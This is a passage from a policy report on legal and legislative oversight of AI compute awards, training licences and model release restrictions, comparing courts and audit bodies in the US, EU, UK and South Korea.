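The order limits government access to 30 days but doesn't specify what happens after that. De Mooy would set a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

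Release is a sensible default for the models this framework covers. They are closed, so the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours. If a problem is discovered late, some harm will already have been done, but the government can stop it from growing. The same default would be much riskier for an open model, since nobody can recall the copies. A body that licensed training could let a run start by default if it also had the power to stop the run partway.

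Officials can get around a fixed deadline. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, normally has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. When time runs short, companies often withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the review. They agree to this because they may otherwise be refused. AI developers would face the same pressure to refile, particularly if every safety fix counted as a new model. A better rule would give officials a short fixed period, perhaps five working days, to retest a fix.

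### Counting the reviews

The investment committee publishes yearly figures on its takeover reviews but keeps individual cases confidential. In 2023 companies filed 233 full notices and the committee opened 128 investigations. De Mooy wants similar yearly figures for AI, covering the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcome.

The numbers of models reviewed and restricted matter because the public has heard only about the disputes. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 stayed in limited preview for 12. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the government's record in that period is closer to three restrictions in 30 reviews, which would make restriction unusual, or three in three, which would mean a developer should expect a delay every time.

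Officials held back GPT-5.6 with a request, so a count that includes only formal orders is easy to evade. The law should require the count to include any request from an official to delay a release or limit who may use a model. It should also set a consequence for missing reports. De Mooy suggests requiring notice to Congress or an inspector general (an official who investigates a department from within) and having the scheme expire if the lapses continue.

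### A notice of refusal

A public body can give an applicant most of what it needs, even when the reasons for a refusal are sensitive, by writing one version for the public and another for the applicant. The table summarises a model notice for a case in which the National Compute Office refuses the hospitals' request for 2,000 chips on security grounds. A dash means that the hospitals' copy adds nothing to the public one.

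| Part of the notice | Published version | Added in the hospitals' copy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The office refuses 2,000 H100s for six months | — |
| Legal ground | Poor security against theft of the model, a ground listed in the statute | — |
| Standard | Eleven published security requirements, all compulsory | — |
| Findings | The hospitals meet nine of the eleven | The two they miss: contractors can copy the weights alone, and access logs last 7 days instead of 180 |
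| Evidence | The application, an inspection and one classified report | A summary of the report: criminals recently broke into the company that hosts the hospitals' data |
| Hospitals' reply | They will tighten access within a month; the office answers that training would start sooner | The full exchange |
| Withheld | The source of the report, to protect an informant; an official outside the office reviews this after 180 days | — |
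| Way back | The office reserves the chips for 15 working days and inspects again within five days of a fix | The inspector's contact details |
| Challenge | Where to appeal, and by when | — |

The public version leaves out which two requirements the hospitals miss, because a thief would then know where to look. The hospitals can still correct both faults without seeing the classified report. If that report were the office's only evidence, the office would have to give the hospitals a summary specific enough for them to dispute, and have someone outside the office who has a security clearance read the original.

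The Commerce Department could have filled in most of this form on 12 June. It could have named its legal power and reported that a set of prompts made Fable 5 find and exploit software flaws. It could also have told Anthropic that, to get the decision reversed, it had to block the prompts and submit the model for another test. Anthropic published roughly this much on 30 June without revealing the prompts. The department would have had trouble filling in the row for the standard it applied, because it had no published rule on how serious a bypass had to be to justify action.

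## Giving refused applicants and the public access to a court

The hospitals' refusal notice ends with the place and deadline for an appeal. That information is of little use unless a court can overturn the refusal while the National Compute Office still has chips to award. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, properly reasoned and fairly made, but it rarely decides who should have won. If the hospitals succeed, the office must usually reconsider their application, and it may refuse them again with better reasons.

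### A refused award in the United States

If the office were a US federal agency, the hospitals would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a 1983 case about car safety rules. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

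The hospitals would have a good case if the office had refused them for inexperience but funded an equally inexperienced company. Judges don't rescore applications, so the case would be weak if reviewers had scored the hospitals' project a few points below a rival's.

A court may refuse to hear even a strong challenge to an agency's decision. The US Administrative Procedure Act bars review of matters that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and these often include spending choices. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a programme that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress had given the agency a lump sum for health care, and no statute mentioned the programme. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency normally has discretion over how to divide a lump sum, so the children's families could not challenge the closure as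 arbitrary. The Court added that agencies must still obey any limits in the statute and that courts can still hear constitutional claims.

The wording of the mandate affects whether a refused applicant can sue. If Congress gives the office $300 million "for AI research", a court may have no standard to apply. If Congress reserves 30% of the chips for health and public-interest science, a court can check whether the office has kept to that share.

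An applicant that wins chips and then loses them may have to sue in a different court. In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the government keep withholding money from teacher-training grants it had cancelled. The majority thought the states suing over the grants were in effect trying to enforce contracts, which is a matter for the Court of Federal Claims, the court that hears claims for money against the government. In August 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to medical research grants, but it let a district court hear challenges to the policy behind the cancellations. Both orders were provisional, so the law could still change.

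If the hospitals never received an award, they have no contract to enforce, so their claim should stay in a district court. They would be worse off if the office cancelled their award in the third month, because their claim might then go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can usually award money but can't order the office to switch the chips back on, and a half-trained model is of little use to a doctor. It is also unclear whether a promise of chip time counts as a money claim. District courts still decide some disputes over cancelled awards. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that one overturned the Energy Department's cancellation of $82.1 million in clean energy grants.

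### A refused licence and *Loper Bright*

A developer that fails to get a training licence usually has a stronger claim in court than a member of the public, because a licensing statute normally specifies who qualifies. If the office "shall" license anyone who meets eleven security requirements, a developer that meets all eleven has an entitlement, and the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes it away. If the office only "may" license such a developer, the claim is much weaker. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) therefore advises regulators to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

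Judges also decide for themselves what the statute means. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now find the best reading of the statute, and they treat the agency's view as advice.

Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP but doesn't specify whether compute spent on synthetic data or repeated work counts. Before *Loper Bright* (2024), a court would probably have upheld an agency's decision to count everything, because that reading was reasonable. Now a judge without technical staff has to choose, and judges in different parts of the country may choose differently. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency the power to define what counts, which *Loper Bright* still permits.

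The ruling doesn't cover findings of fact. In a May 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's technical judgements. If a developer challenged an order under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide what "imminent catastrophic risk" means but would mostly accept the agency's account of what the model can do.

### A chip denial

Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A chip company that is refused an export licence can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department. After that, it can argue in court only that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so a careless decision will probably stand.

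The customer abroad has even less protection. The seller applies for the licence, so the customer may never receive a decision to contest. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department doesn't publish the letters that impose a licence requirement on one company, and that it has sent them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A laboratory in a third country might therefore learn only that its order won't arrive.

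Constitutional claims can still succeed. The Pentagon had publicly listed Hesai, a Chinese sensor company, as a "Chinese military company", which damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held in Hesai's case that before imposing such a label, the government must notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. However, an unpublicized refusal to license a sale carries no such label, and a foreign company without substantial ties to the United States generally can't claim these rights.

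### One company, two courts

The best recent evidence on how American judges treat a security decision against an AI developer comes from a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

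In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The government gave all its reasoning in a four-page memorandum, which an official prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The government mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the military has deployed it. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but he declared, without discussing any, that none was available. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

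Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also held that Anthropic had a right to be notified and to reply beforehand, partly because it could easily have corrected the mistake about its technology.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these military uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Thayer had similarly objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates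 by reserving control over lawful military uses.

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws differ and partly because some tested the Pentagon's account harder than others. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October, so the disagreement may not last. For now, a developer that loses a licence on security grounds can't predict how closely a court will examine the decision. A legislature can at least settle which court hears the case. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, notes that the law behind the Washington case gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly. Skipping the trial court removes a stage but leaves less opportunity to test evidence.

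### The European Union

A company that loses a contest run by the European Commission or EuroHPC can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and generally has two months to do so. Where officials have made a complex technical or economic assessment, the court looks only for a manifest error. In practice, judges check that the facts were accurate, that the evidence could support the conclusion, and that the officials followed the procedure and gave reasons. They would leave alone a reviewer's judgement that a training plan was weak, but would annul a refusal made on the grounds that the applicant had never trained a model of 100 billion parameters if its application had documented one.

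The court has much more power over fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can replace the Commission's figure with a lower or higher one. If the Commission fined a company with a turnover of €2 billion the maximum of €60 million, the court could reduce the fine to €20 million because it considered the breach less serious, without having to find a manifest error.

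The EU has no training licence. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. EU judges would review such an order under the ordinary standard, which is more deferential than the one they apply to fines, even though the order may cost the company far more. If withdrawing a model cost a company €5 million a day, its losses would exceed a €60 million fine after 12 days.

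Member states issue export licences for chips and chipmaking machines under common EU rules, so a refused exporter normally sues in its national courts.

### The United Kingdom

In England, a refused applicant can ask the Administrative Court for judicial review, but must do so promptly and within three months at most. The court can quash a decision that was illegal, procedurally unfair or irrational. Irrationality is hard to prove, and courts expect little explanation of a competitive award. In 2003 the Court of Appeal considered the refusal of a grant to the Asha Foundation by the Millennium Commission, which distributed lottery money. The commission had told the foundation only that its application was less attractive than others. The judges accepted that as a sufficient reason, because explaining in detail why the commission preferred some of many applications would be a heavy burden.

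A losing company can also challenge the winner's award as a subsidy. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, free compute for a company normally counts as a subsidy if its value, added to the company's other small public support, exceeds £315,000 over three years. Anyone whose interests the subsidy may affect can go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, usually within a month of the award's publication, and the tribunal can order the winner to pay the money back. But the tribunal applies the same principles as judicial review, and it dismissed the first challenge under the act, a recycling company's complaint about a council's waste service. Winning a challenge also doesn't give the challenger the chips its rival loses.

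The table compares the main routes in the three systems.

| | Refused award | Refused training licence | Chip denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | District court, unless the law leaves the choice to the agency | District court, or an appeals court that the statute names | Appeal within the Commerce Department, then constitutional claims or claims that it exceeded its powers |
| European Union | General Court for awards by EU bodies | No licence exists; the General Court reviews Commission orders to restrict or withdraw a model | National courts |
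| United Kingdom | Administrative Court, or the Competition Appeal Tribunal for the winner's subsidy | No licence exists; a statute could create a full appeal to a tribunal | Internal appeal, then the Administrative Court |

### Who can challenge an approval

A company that is refused permission can usually challenge the decision in court because the decision was about that company, but a person who fears the consequences of an approval often can't. In the United States, a claimant needs standing, which means showing a concrete and imminent injury that the decision caused and that a court can remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that doctors who objected to relaxed rules on an abortion drug lacked standing, because they didn't prescribe the drug and couldn't show that the rules injured them.

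A developer that is refused a licence only has to point to its refusal letter to show a court that it was harmed. But suppose the office licenses a training run and a nurse believes the finished model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. The nurse would have to show that the model will have this ability, that someone will misuse it, and that the attack will probably reach that hospital. A court would almost certainly call this speculative.

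Courts have sometimes accepted a small risk spread over many people as grounds to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 for each person, but the group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or more of them would probably develop it. This reasoning requires a known rate of harm, which nobody has for the disasters that a training licence is meant to prevent.

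EU law also restricts who can sue. Someone challenging a decision not addressed to them must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a case by families from several countries who said the EU's climate targets were too weak. Climate change affected each of them differently, but it affected everybody, so none of them had standing.

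English courts require only that a claimant have a sufficient interest in the matter. In 1994 a campaign group, the World Development Movement, persuaded the High Court that the government had acted unlawfully in funding a dam in Malaysia with money meant for development aid. No refused applicant would have brought that case. In 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade won an appeal over licences to export arms to Saudi Arabia, and ministers had to reconsider how they assessed the risk that Saudi forces would misuse the weapons.

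If refused applicants can sue but the public can't, officials who want to avoid lawsuits may approve too much. An office that wrongly refuses a company may have to defend itself in court, but one that wrongly approves a dangerous training run probably won't, at least until something goes wrong. However, opponents could use a broad right to sue to delay every large project, whatever its merits.

As a compromise, EU environmental law lets a qualifying environmental organisation ask an EU institution to review its own decision, and challenge an unsatisfactory reply in court. A licensing law could give accredited safety and consumer groups the same right, with 30 days to request a review, and require the office to answer with reasons. In the United States, Congress can create a right to request a review, but a group that can't show an injury still couldn't challenge the answer in federal court.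 An inspector general or a committee of Congress would have to pursue the complaint instead.

### Is a training licence a restraint on speech?

Courts in the United States are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. A developer might argue that training or releasing a model is a form of speech, and that requiring a licence beforehand is therefore a prior restraint.

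Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely mainly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, whose encryption program the government treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. In 1996 a district court agreed with Bernstein that software could be protected speech. The appeals court didn't extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than communicating ideas to a reader. Weights are similar, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn a developer's ideas. But the Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is still open.

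Mark and Scher expect courts to judge a ban on publishing AI research much more strictly than a licensing scheme for models. To justify a ban, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A licensing scheme would face a lighter test, even if models count as speech, as long as it had procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after a cinema owner in Baltimore showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The censor had to license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, the court had to rule promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unlawful.

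A training licence with these safeguards might give the office 30 days to object to a run. If the office objected, it would have to file a case itself, and the run could start if the office missed the deadline. A scheme with no time limit, like the testing programme in S. 2938, would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

Defenders of licensing reply that training is an industrial activity and that a FLOP threshold does not depend on the content of a model's output. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not consider the content of the event. A rule about securing weights against theft also looks unrelated to content. This argument is weaker if officials test a model's answers. Refusing a licence because those answers include instructions for making a pathogen is a decision about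 content, even if justified, so a careful legislature would include the safeguards for such refusals.

Lin's ruling suggests that a developer may not need this argument. If officials refuse a licence because the company criticised the government, the court doesn't have to decide whether a model is speech, because the criticism plainly is. Refusing an award raises fewer speech problems, since the government has wide freedom to choose which projects it funds, but it still can't use funding to punish a critic.

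### Making the government prove its case first

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

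Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the company. Judges would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce acts first, and the developer can then ask for a hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof.

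*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defending the approach. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangers at work. Mowshowitz answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should block first and argue afterwards. Workplace safety law supports Mowshowitz's side because it lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, though the order lasts at most five days.

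The better rule depends on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a wrongful block costs $50 million a day, and a dangerous model left on sale has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from leaving it on sale is $1 billion a day, so blocking first is cheaper if officials have more than about a 5% chance of being right. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the bottom of the draft's range, the expected loss is $1 million a day, and officials would need a 98% chance of being right. These figures are invented and leave out deaths, but they show that one rule can't suit every case the draft covers.

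A longer court case increases the harm from both mistakes by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Under the draft, an evaluator has 72 hours to report an imminent risk. If the Commerce Department then took a week to write its petition and the court took 17 days, a dangerous model could stay on sale for 27 days.

The calculation also assumes honest officials. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company the executive branch had targeted, and Anthropic has reason to worry, given the pretext that Lin found and the sudden export controls on its models. But a court-first rule protects the company only if officials can't use another power instead. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls. If so, the government could have restricted Fable 5 in June even under the bill. If the clause that reserves suspension to the Commerce Department and the courts does cover export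 controls, the draft needs to say so. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, though its firmest commitment concerns how the bill overrides state laws.

A short emergency order would have most of the benefits of both approaches. The Secretary could block a model at once, but the order would end after seven days unless a judge extended it. The judge would weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of not blocking it, and the law would forbid a second order on the same facts. A developer could then lose at most a week to a baseless order, less than half the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

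### Court time and six-month rounds

A six-month award of chips lasts about 182 days. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit expedited that case and still took 200 days to decide it. Lin's final ruling came after 171 days. If the hospitals won on day 171 of a round, only 11 days of chip time would remain, enough for about 6% of their planned training run. US and English courts also don't normally award damages merely because a decision was unlawful, so a late win may bring only the right to apply again.

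An early court order can pause a decision so that the applicant still has something to gain by winning the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Judge Lin paused the government-wide ban on 26 March, 17 days after the lawsuit began. But the D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on 8 April, giving more weight to the military's need to secure AI during a conflict than to financial harm to one company. In a compute case, an order that freezes the hospitals' chips also stops whoever won them from using them. Judges will hesitate to idle 2,000 chips before they have examined the case fully.

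Companies that lose bids for US government contracts have a faster alternative to court. They can complain to GAO, the audit office of Congress, usually within ten days, and GAO must decide within 100 days. The agency generally has to pause the contract until then. In the 2024 fiscal year bidders filed about 1,800 cases. About half of those that GAO counts in its effectiveness rate ended with some relief, often because the agency corrected itself before a ruling. This is good evidence that a specialist forum with a deadline changes decisions. But the system covers contracts, not ordinary grants, and 100 days is more than half of a six-month round.

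A specialist compute tribunal could work faster than a general court, which would have to learn how a training run works in each case. A judge, an engineer and someone with experience of running research competitions could recalculate scores, inspect training plans and, with security clearances, read classified evidence. But such people are scarce, many have worked for applicants, and a tribunal that hears cases from the same office every month may start to share the office's outlook. Allowing appeals to an ordinary court on points of law would limit the damage if that happened. The members would also have to be part-time if there were few cases. For example, if the office refuses 40 applicants a year and a quarter of them appeal, the tribunal hears only ten cases. In the United States, the Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress can protect tribunal members from dismissal by a president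 whose officials lose a case.

An internal appeal is cheaper and can take only days, but it often fails because the people who made the decision also judge the complaint, as in Motif's case. A better version would use reviewers who had no part in the decision, with a chair from outside the office. The applicant would have five working days to object, and the reviewers would have ten to answer each point in writing. If the applicant then went to the tribunal or a court, the case would be shorter because the record would already contain both sides' arguments.

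None of this helps if the office has already given away every chip. It could freeze the disputed award for those 15 working days, but that would make the winner wait because of a mistake the office may not have made. It could instead hold back 1,000 of its 10,000 chips in each round and lend them to short jobs that can stop at a day's notice. If the hospitals won their appeal, they could start at half speed the next morning and receive the other 1,000 chips in the next round. No other winner would have to stop training.

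## Oversight by legislatures, auditors and citizens' panels

A court can order the National Compute Office to reconsider its refusal of the hospitals, but it can't decide whether the office has too many chips or gives too many of them to chatbots. Nobody can sue over a lawful, fair contest on the grounds that it served a poor purpose. Questions of purpose are for the legislature that wrote the office's mandate, which needs some way to find out what the office has done since. Auditors can supply much of that information, and some governments also ask citizens for their views.

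### What a legislature can do once the law is in force

Funding is a legislature's strongest means of controlling an agency, because most agencies need new money approved every year. Legislators can cut an agency's budget or attach conditions to it. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from spending its budget on most direct cooperation with China. A legislature could use a similar condition to stop the compute office from giving any one company more than 2,000 chips, without changing the office's founding law.

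A budget vote is most useful when legislators know what they are funding. South Korea's science ministry planned to open its 4.7 trillion won frontier programme to applicants only after the National Assembly had passed the budget, so members would vote before seeing the call for applications. The Assembly can cut a spending proposal but can't raise one without the government's consent. It could release half the money at first and the rest once the ministry had published its scoring formula.

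Hearings and written questions put officials on record. In April 2026 a British MP asked how much capacity the country's two public AI clusters, Isambard-AI and Dawn, had in July 2024, July 2025 and that month. A minister replied six days later, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. Such questions take almost no effort to ask, and specifying dates makes it harder for ministers to answer with plans for future capacity.

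In the United States, the Senate can also reject the president's nominee to lead an agency. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not change that power, so confirmation is now the main way American legislators can affect who runs a compute agency. Senators can ask a nominee what they would do if the White House called about an applicant, and quote the answer later.

Congress can require the office to report each large award 30 days before the chips move, but it can't let a single committee or chamber cancel the award. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a cancellation needs a new law, which the president can veto. The notice still gives members a month to object in public.

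An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the agency, as the seven-year limit in S. 2938 would. Texas has the longest experience with such limits. Most of its state agencies are due for review about every 12 years and close unless the legislature renews them. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977, though most survive with changes.

### Patrols and alarms

Legislators have little time for any one agency. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature inspects a selection of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives people rights to information, hearings and appeals, and steps in when somebody uses them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seems to neglect its agencies has often chosen fire-alarm oversight,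 which takes less of legislators' time and directs them to problems that voters care about.

Hall and Miler (2008) point out that oversight prompted by complaints depends on individual legislators deciding to intervene. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe how committee chairs use the complaints of dissatisfied groups to look good to those groups and to constituents, so a well-connected complainant probably gets more help. Legislators must also decide whom to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, examined when legislators can learn from people who know more than they do. Roughly, a complaint is informative if the complainant wants what the legislator wants, or would lose something by lying.

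Oversight seems to change what agencies do. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that congressional hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' behaviour, even though Congress is badly organised to hold them. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

Oversight that relies on complaints suits a body that makes thousands of small awards. No committee could read every decision, but if the body treats small universities badly, dozens of them will complain. A body that makes a few large decisions a year produces very few losers, and they may keep quiet because they want other government support. Motif, for instance, was part of a bid for another government AI programme when it lost its place in South Korea's contest. A company that receives too many chips won't report it,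 and the people an unsafe training run might harm don't know it is happening.

Alarms raised in South Korea did more to bring out information than to change decisions. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the ministry released the top scores only after criticism, two days after it eliminated Motif. Criticism also led it to release the full table a week later, but the result stood.

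Inspectors can review every decision when there are so few. If the compute office awards 2,000 chips to each of five applicants every six months, it makes ten awards a year. If one of those is bad, an inspector who samples two has an 80% chance of missing it. An inspector could review all ten in under three months by spending a week on each. The best arrangement for such a body is to inspect every large award routinely and use complaints to help decide what to examine more closely.

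### A patrol of 853 bodies

South Korea's National Assembly audits the whole government every autumn, with each committee questioning the bodies in its field for about three weeks. In 2026 the Assembly listed a record 853 bodies, and Park Se-jun (2026) reports in *정책 검증 실종, 쇼츠에 묻힌 민생… 2년 연속 'F학점 국감'* that about a third of those with video records received no questions. A civic group that has monitored the audits for 28 years gave the 2026 audit an F for the second year in a row, according to Segye Ilbo's editorial *2년 연속 'F학점' 국감… 무용론 안 들리나* (2026).

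At a hearing on 6 October, the opposition member Park Jeong-ha told the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, that South Korea's model contest had achieved far too little for its publicity, and compared suspicions about it to a notorious property scandal. Bae answered that the second evaluation had strengthened the country's place as the world's third AI power, as Seo and Ahn (2026) report in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*. The same session covered data leaks at telecoms, shopping and food-delivery companies and hacking in the banks, according to Ahn and Seo (2026) in *독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"*. Bae could repeat the government's position without much difficulty.

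When members questioned NIPA, the agency that ran the evaluations, on 15 October, they had its own records. These showed that five of the eight assessors in the extra selection, which let Motif in, had judged earlier rounds, and three had sat in the round that cut Naver Cloud and NC AI. Choi (2026) reports in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* that, across all of NIPA's programmes over five years, 4,326 of its 7,521 registered assessors never assessed anything. The busiest tenth of the rest did 38% of the reviews, about 14 each, while the others averaged fewer than three.

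Reusing assessors made the extra selection less of a second chance for the two teams that had just lost, because some of the same people would have judged them again. It doesn't prove bias, since experienced people may judge better and the country has few AI specialists. NIPA's head promised to look at repeat assessors, and the ministry said it would check the overlap. The Assembly will learn the outcome only if someone asks again, perhaps a year later.

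### What auditors can check

Legislators seldom have time to go through 7,521 names, so many rely on a national audit office. Auditors can see files that applicants and journalists can't. At the compute office, they could check whether each winner met the entry conditions, whether the scores follow from the published formula, whether assessors declared their interests and whether the winners used their chips. An auditor who had recalculated South Korea's results could have told the ministry before publication that the choice of 100 as full marks determined who was eliminated.

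Audit offices usually cannot legally say that a different policy would have been better. British law, for example, bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a department's objectives. It could report that the compute office missed its 30% target for health and public-interest science, but not that the target should have been 50%.

Inspectors general do similar work from inside American departments and can also investigate fraud, but they are easier for a president to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. The head of GAO has a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. Since *Slaughter*, that protection makes GAO the safer choice for checking an agency that the president directs. South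 Korea's audit board comes under the president, although the National Assembly can ask it to investigate a particular matter.

### What three audit offices found

The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) contains the clearest recent findings on public computing. The science department (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) were too slow to replace the national supercomputer, ARCHER2, and had no overall computing strategy until recently. ARCHER2 will probably close 13 months before its successor can start. The new machine may cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years.

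The auditors also looked at 30 large projects that UKRI had approved at a total of £2.04 billion. Only 58% of current projects reported no major issue that threatened their intended results. Some early business cases badly underestimated the difficulty, partly because UKRI didn't at first challenge research councils that wanted their own projects funded. UKRI spent £46 million of a £49 million budget for upgrading a research aircraft, then decided to retire it. For 20 months it also refused to let any project spend money early, though it knew others were running late, and it underspent by £81 million.

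Three months later the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee questioned the officials responsible in *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026). UKRI's chief executive accepted that UKRI had measured the performance of its facilities inconsistently, and described about ten measures on which the department now holds him to account. Emran Mian, the department's top official, said the government will no longer simply buy the fastest chips for the AI Research Resource, which is getting more than £1 billion. It wants a system that can hold several kinds of chip, so that British chip companies have a first large customer.

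That choice affects researchers who train models, because much of their software is written for Nvidia's chips. The chair welcomed the answer, and the next member asked about funding streams and university deficits. The hearing usefully put the new policy on the public record, but members missed a chance to ask how much computing the country would give up for it.

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported on the EU's AI policy since 2018. It concluded that the EU had "little success in developing Europe’s AI ecosystem", as quoted in Research Professional News' *Audit finds EU has not kept up with other global powers*. The auditors estimated that by 2020 the EU trailed the United States by more than €10 billion a year in venture capital for AI. According to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*, they also called the investment targets outdated and vague.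 The main target, €20 billion a year, combined public and private money without fixing what each country should contribute, so no single government could be said to have missed it.

Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy* adds that the auditors found poor monitoring of EU-funded projects. Their audit is now dated, because most of the EU's AI Factories came after it. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the EU had 19 AI Factories by spring 2026, with 13 smaller "antennas" to widen access. The European Court of Auditors also audits the accounts of joint undertakings such as EuroHPC every year. The European Parliament uses these audits when it votes on whether to approve how EU bodies spent their budgets.

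A legislature should be slow to trust a compute office's unaudited figures on who received chips and what they did with them, because agencies have made mistakes in reporting even their own use of AI. American agencies have to publish lists of the ways they use AI. In December 2023 GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but that 15 of the 20 lists had gaps or errors. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

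The auditors examined plans, spending and records, which they are best at assessing. Their findings do not address who should have received compute, and a body that loses little money can still choose the wrong projects year after year.

### South Korea's panel

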